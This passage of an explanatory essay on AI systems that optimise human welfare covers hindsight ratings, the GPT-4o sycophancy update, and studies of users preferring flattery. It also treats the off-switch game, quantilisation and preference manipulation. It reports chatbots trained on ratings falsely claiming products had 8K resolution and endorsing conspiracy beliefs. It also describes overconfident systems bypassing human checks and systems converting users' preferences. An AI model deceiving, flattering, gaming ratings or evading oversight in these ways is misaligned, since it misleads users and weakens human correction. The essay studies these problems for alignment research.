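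Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 10% chance that the only one she can afford has it. Buying the television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If an honest chatbot tells her the chance is 10%, she buys nothing, and both values are 0. If a second chatbot instead assures her that the television has 8K, she becomes 95% sure and buys it.

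foresight value = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

hindsight value = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, the false assurance scores 0.9 higher than the honest answer, but the honest answer will usually score higher if she rates the conversation afterwards.

### Rating after the outcome

Waiting until customers had used their purchases before asking for ratings would be slow, and would let people come to harm if the advice was dangerous. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome instead. A language model predicts what the customer would probably do and what would happen next, and the rater sees this before giving a *hindsight rating*. The developer can leave the conversation out of the instructions for simulating the outcome, so that a chatbot gains nothing by sounding optimistic.

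Hindsight simulation removes the reward for misleading the customer, but the simulation itself can still be wrong. If it consistently overrates a brand of television, a chatbot trained on the simulated outcomes will learn to recommend that brand.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and course advising. For training, they used ratings from a language model instead of people. When they trained a chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation, its ratings rose steadily while the measured utility of its advice fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the options had it.

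They then tested two versions of a shopping chatbot on 200 people. Each person had to look for a product that met a particular requirement. Participants could ask the chatbot about that requirement and the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

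| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Measured utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows the ratings a company would see if it asked for them only at the end of the chat, and the difference there is small enough to be due to chance. Yet people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have been better off buying nothing, which counts as zero utility. That chatbot's immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with how well people's purchases turned out, so they failed even on relative accuracy.

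These numbers may not apply to real chatbots. The version people used was Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and it learned from immediate ratings alone, whereas commercial developers also reward accuracy and other qualities. The participants chose among prewritten questions, got answers the researchers had generated in advance, and were not shopping for things they needed.

The utility score is also a poor measure of welfare. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. This is a reasonable way to score a staged purchase, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would have enjoyed the product.

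A hindsight rating is a form of remembered utility and has the same faults. For example, a customer may judge a holiday mainly by its best day and its last. In the shopping study, the researchers immediately told people the one fact that mattered. No single fact can show whether advice about leaving a husband was good, and the effects of that advice may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when causes and effects are more complicated.

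### The update that users liked

Commercial chatbots have shown a similar problem outside the laboratory. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to agree with users or flatter them when it would be more accurate or useful not to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

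OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things like whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company says each change had looked beneficial individually, but it didn't report how much the new signal alone added to the sycophancy.

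How the update passed its tests is clearer evidence against relying on ratings. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred and how they used it. The results suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Much of the evidence in the final check was the same kind used in training, so it was likely to share the same errors, as with the dementia pain scales.

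In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to whether users were satisfied in the long term. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it will help less if they never find out that the advice was bad.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Several experiments suggest that people like sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot left participants less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more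 and were more willing to use it again.

Flattery may be pleasant, so a high rating can accurately reflect how a conversation felt. But the flattery may make another part of the person's life worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral or a challenging one. But people assigned to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Part of the reason seems to be that the chatbot came closer to making them feel as well understood as the people in their lives did. People asked only to rate the chatbot would have no reason to report this drop in satisfaction.

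Other results suggest that the appeal of flattery has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the default had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

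In one study, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, and the quality of their final emails was about the same whichever version they used.

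A developer who trained on these ratings would have a reason to make the accurate version more like the default, but no clear reason to make it more flattering than the default. That is somewhat reassuring, but on one test the default already sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so a modest preference for extra flattery could have gone undetected. The accurate version was also told to point out problems in people's reasoning, and they may have disliked its manner. If so, a more tactful chatbot could be just as accurate and get better ratings.

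Some people object to flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users wrote online about its sycophancy. In about 9% of the discussions, users raised serious concerns, such as that it could validate harmful thoughts, and in about 1% they said it made the chatbot's judgements impossible to trust. Others welcomed it as emotional support. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their posts are a poor guide to how the average user rates a flattering answer when she doesn't notice the flattery.

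### Advice that people never regret

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They used software to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. They call this risk *disempowerment potential*. The most common severe cases, which risked distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

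Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Training only on signals like these could make such answers more common.

These results don't show that the users were worse off. Few people rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The software also analyzed each conversation separately, so the results usually don't include what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want somebody else to decide. A tired woman who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister may be glad of the help and never wish she had written it herself.

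In a few conversations, though, users described what they did next. In about 50 cases, they had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or helped write, and many regretted it at once. Some said, "It wasn't me." If these users liked the draft when they first read it, they would have rated it highly then but poorly after sending it. Hindsight ratings could help prevent this kind of advice.

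In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still believed what they had been told. In the shopping study, the researchers told buyers whether the television had 8K, but nobody had told these users that the conspiracy wasn't real, so asking them again later might well have produced the same high rating.

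## How can a welfare-optimising AI allow for its own errors?

The shopping chatbot that promised 8K televisions was rewarded in training for high ratings, with no allowance for ratings that might be wrong. A system that acts on estimates of people's welfare could allow for errors by treating people's choices as clues to what is good for them, avoiding extreme actions, comparing its estimates with what people report later, or leaving the final decision to them.

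### Treating choices as evidence

In an *assistance game*, an AI system tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles: the system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A platform that ranks posts by engagement treats clicks as the goal, but a system in an assistance game would treat a click as evidence with several possible explanations, as the party host did with the nearly empty bowl of potato chips.

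*Inverse reward design* applies the same idea to a designer's instructions. Suppose a designer with ordinary care homes in mind tells a system to keep residents calm. The system would treat her instruction as good evidence of what she wants in those homes, but weak evidence that she wants residents sedated to keep them calm. It could then ask her before sedating anyone.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used an assistance game to work out when a system has reason to let a person switch it off. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it. Suppose the act has a 60% chance of making her 10 points better off and a 40% chance of making her 10 points worse off, and switching off is worth 0.

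acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

asking a person who always judges rightly = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth more because she blocks the act whenever it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system believes the act could turn out either well or badly. The reasoning is the same as for Jill's blood test, except that here the information comes from the patient.

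If the person judges wrongly with probability e, she will block some good acts and allow some bad ones:

asking = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Asking becomes worse than acting without asking when e passes 0.4, because she is then more likely to misjudge the act than the act is to go wrong. If the interruption lowered her welfare by 1 point, the threshold would be 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but agree that some people shouldn't have the switch, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool.

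The argument for asking a person before acting depends on the system accurately estimating how likely it is to be wrong. Overconfidence makes human supervision more valuable, but it can also remove the system's reason to accept it. Suppose a good result is worth 10, a bad one −10 and not acting 0. The person errs 10% of the time, and the system estimates a 95% chance of a good result when the true chance is 60%. The system calculates that acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it acts. At the true chance, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5.

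Making the system extremely uncertain isn't a good solution either. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A system that learns from behaviour also has to work out which behaviour is a mistake. The amnesiac with two toasters might not mind electric shocks, or he might hate them and forget them, and his choices are consistent with both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. It can't even rule out the theory that people always try to get the opposite of what they want. A system therefore needs some assumptions about how people err before it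 can learn from their choices. Research on impact bias and duration neglect could supply a few.

Benavoli and colleagues tested the off-switch result with software that learns preferences from examples. It learned an imaginary person's taste in risotto from comparisons such as a preference for 6.5 units of butter over 3.5. They also let the person make random mistakes when two options were nearly equally good. They confirmed that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But a formula generated the comparisons, so the test can't show whether real people's mistakes are as harmless as random ones. The comparisons also show only which recipe the person prefers, not by how much, which a system needs to know to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely disaster.

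### Limiting how hard a system optimises

A system with faulty estimates will usually do less damage if it doesn't push them to extremes. One method is to subtract a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour:

score = estimated welfare − λ × departure from ordinary behaviour

where λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Suppose the care-home system estimates that sedating everyone would produce a welfare of 9, and that better activities would produce 7. Sedation departs from ordinary care by 5 units and the activities by 1. With no penalty, the system chooses sedation. If λ is 1, sedation scores 4 and the activities score 6, so it chooses the activities without having to know what is wrong with sedation.

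The penalty applies equally to changes for the better. If the home's nurses have underrated pain for years, treating it properly would be a large departure from ordinary care. Somebody also has to decide how to measure departures, and a system could do a lot of harm through changes the measure leaves out.

*Quantilisation* limits optimisation by choosing at random among options with high estimates. The system starts with the actions people ordinarily take in a situation, keeps the tenth with the highest estimates, and picks one of these at random in proportion to how often people take it. The system is therefore at most ten times as likely as people to take any given action. If carers would do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, the system would do it at most once in 1,000. A system that always picked the action with the highest estimate would choose the disaster every time if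 it mistakenly gave that option the highest estimate.

This protection depends on the quality of the behaviour it starts from. If most carers ignore quiet residents, most of the options will involve ignoring them. The system also gives up the best actions along with the most dangerous ones. A risk of one in 1,000 is also serious when a system makes a million decisions a day.

Rules are another way to limit optimisation. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) compares AI systems that learn to maximise a reward with act utilitarians, who judge every act by whether it produces the most good. Roff suggests that AI researchers consider constraints on action, which philosophers have long proposed as a remedy for the theory's worst results. A care-home system, for example, might have a rule against sedating anyone without a medical reason. But utilitarians who adopt rules face a familiar dilemma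 when breaking one seems likely to do more good. If the system breaks the rule whenever its estimates favour doing so, it is relying on those estimates again, but it will sometimes do harm if it never breaks the rule.

### Checking estimates against later reports

If a system predicts that people will rate their welfare at 7 after an operation and they later average 5, it can lower its next forecasts for similar patients by 2. Because nobody can measure future feelings in advance, *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) suggests letting people try out possible futures in virtual reality. A society would use their reactions to set an AI system's goals and revise those goals as its knowledge improved.

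Virtual reality might help people picture an unfamiliar treatment but is less likely to show them how they would adapt to dialysis over months or years. Reports from people who have lived with the result are better evidence, although they take much longer to arrive than the shoppers' hindsight ratings did.

Later reports also tend to correct overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose treatment A would give patients a welfare of 6 and treatment B would give them 7, but a system estimates 8 for A and 4 for B. It recommends A, corrects its estimate to 6 using patients' reports, and still ranks A above B. Because nobody receives B, the system gets no reports that would correct its estimate of B, and each patient's welfare is one point lower than it could be. The system could avoid this by sometimes recommending B, as in a clinical trial, but some patients would then receive a treatment it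 rates lower, and doctors normally ask patients to consent to that.

### Leaving the final choice to the person

A system can also narrow down the options and let the person choose. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement mathematically and in simulations. In its main example, Alice has three routes, and only the best one has any value to her. When she chooses among all three, she mistakes the second-best route for the best 10% of the time. If a map service shows her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best, because she never confuses those two.

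A map service that shared Alice's preferences exactly would have shown her the best two routes, and she would still have confused them 10% of the time. A service that wrongly ranked the worst route second helped her more because its mistakes were different from hers.

But the person can only choose from what the system shows her. A service that never showed the two routes that Alice confuses would be worth using only if it included the best route more than 90% of the time. It is also hard for one system to suit everybody. Song and colleagues found cases in which a system could make every type of user better off than choosing alone only if it varied its suggestions at random.

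Unlike Alice's random mistakes, many mistakes about welfare are systematic. A patient who greatly overestimates how miserable dialysis would make her will probably still do so when she chooses from a short list, so leaving the decision to her doesn't correct her forecast. A system could tell her how dialysis patients say they feel, but that would influence the choice it was supposed to leave to her.

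### Changing the person instead of her life

All these methods except the limits on optimisation rely on what people choose or report, and a system can influence both. Suppose a care-home resident misses her daughter and rates her life at 4. A system could try to raise the rating to 8 by arranging for the daughter to visit. It could also persuade the resident that she doesn't need visits, or get her into the habit of saying 8.

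If the system has changed only her answer, her welfare is the same as before and the new rating is wrong. Asking about her mood at random moments might reveal this. If the system has changed what she wants, she may really feel better, and then no measurement of her feelings would show an error. A hedonist would say that her welfare has improved. An objective list theorist could reply that she has lost something good for her, even though the system has stopped her wanting it.

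*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a system might change people's preferences even if its designers never intended it to. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him one, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. He scores the first one −100 by his original standards and each later one +100 by his new standards, so three in a row total +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

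Carroll and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond those particular numbers, for a class of cases in which a system can permanently change a person from one set of preferences to another. If the best average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Some influence is welcome, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change how they think. The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until a fitness app gets him running, after which he loves it. The scores alone therefore can't show whether an influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging what a system does to someone whose preferences may change:

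| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The person's as she would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that, and can still reward harmful influence |
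| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring the future | Rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | That of one version of her, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | That of every version she could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

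Carroll and colleagues argue that platforms use roughly the real-time standard when they train software to maximise clicks over time. This standard only partly resembles Kahneman's sum of moments, because clicks show what Bob wants to see next rather than how he feels. A hedonist can therefore object to Bob's conversion if Bob is now angry and frightened, however much he clicks. But if he became happier, a hedonist would have to count the change as good for him, leaving aside its effects on other people.

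Judging an assistant by the person's initial preferences can fail badly, even though it seems to protect her from manipulation. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps him at it even though he hates the life, because his younger self would have approved. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant using this standard would pull him back to his theories whenever he began to doubt them.

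Shortening the period over which a system plans gives mixed results. A system that looks only one step ahead won't accept Bob's −100 now for the sake of later gains. But it also ignores the trust a platform later loses by showing people clickbait.

The last standard in the table is the safest for the person. It allows a system to influence her only if every version of her would be at least as well satisfied as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, which is fine for a news feed. But a therapy chatbot that did nothing for someone with depression would do harm. Its developers would have to decide which changes in her thinking are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can make that decision for them. Their analysis already assumes that the system knows all of a person's present and possible preferences, so better data wouldn't settle the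 matter. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't make people's preferences the goal. Preferences come from a person's values and reasons, which a list of her preferences leaves out. Preferences may also be incomplete. Someone choosing between two careers may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good, and a system designed to rank every option will produce a ranking she doesn't have. Her preferences may also reflect an oppressive upbringing or include a wish to hurt somebody.

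A common remedy is to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works well if she has got a fact wrong, such as how dialysis patients feel. It works less well if her values change, as they may when she becomes a parent, because her new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that we can't tell from satisfied preferences whether a system respected a person's wishes or shaped them.

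Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant follow standards for being a good assistant. It would admit when it was unsure what a user wanted, help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and let her values develop without manipulating them. It would learn her preferences only as information about how to help her, and it could refuse to help her hurt other people. They argue that developers already do something similar when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful instead of whether they personally like it. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, cites their paper in reporting that most widely used systems are still built on the assumption that matching people's preferences also matches their values.

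People who want to keep preferences as the target can reply that only some preferences should count. Some economists leave out choices made under conditions such as addiction. Other researchers correct preferences for known biases, or give weight to people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish that he didn't want cigarettes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes these approaches and objects that each needs a judgement from outside the preferences themselves about which ones to trust.

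That objection seems right, but it applies to the alternative too, because someone has to decide what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and those people will bring their own preferences. Following an individual's preferences also gives her some protection against other people's ideas of what is good for her. If the agreed standards require an assistant to discourage risky hobbies, a mountaineer may be better off with one that does what she asks.

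The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can learn and satisfy preferences when it is buying groceries, since most people know how much extra they would pay for better tomatoes. Their standards are meant for an assistant that advises someone for years on her work, health and family. To find out whether its advice had improved her life, its developers would still need evidence of her welfare. Much of that evidence would come from her own reports, which the assistant would have had years to influence.
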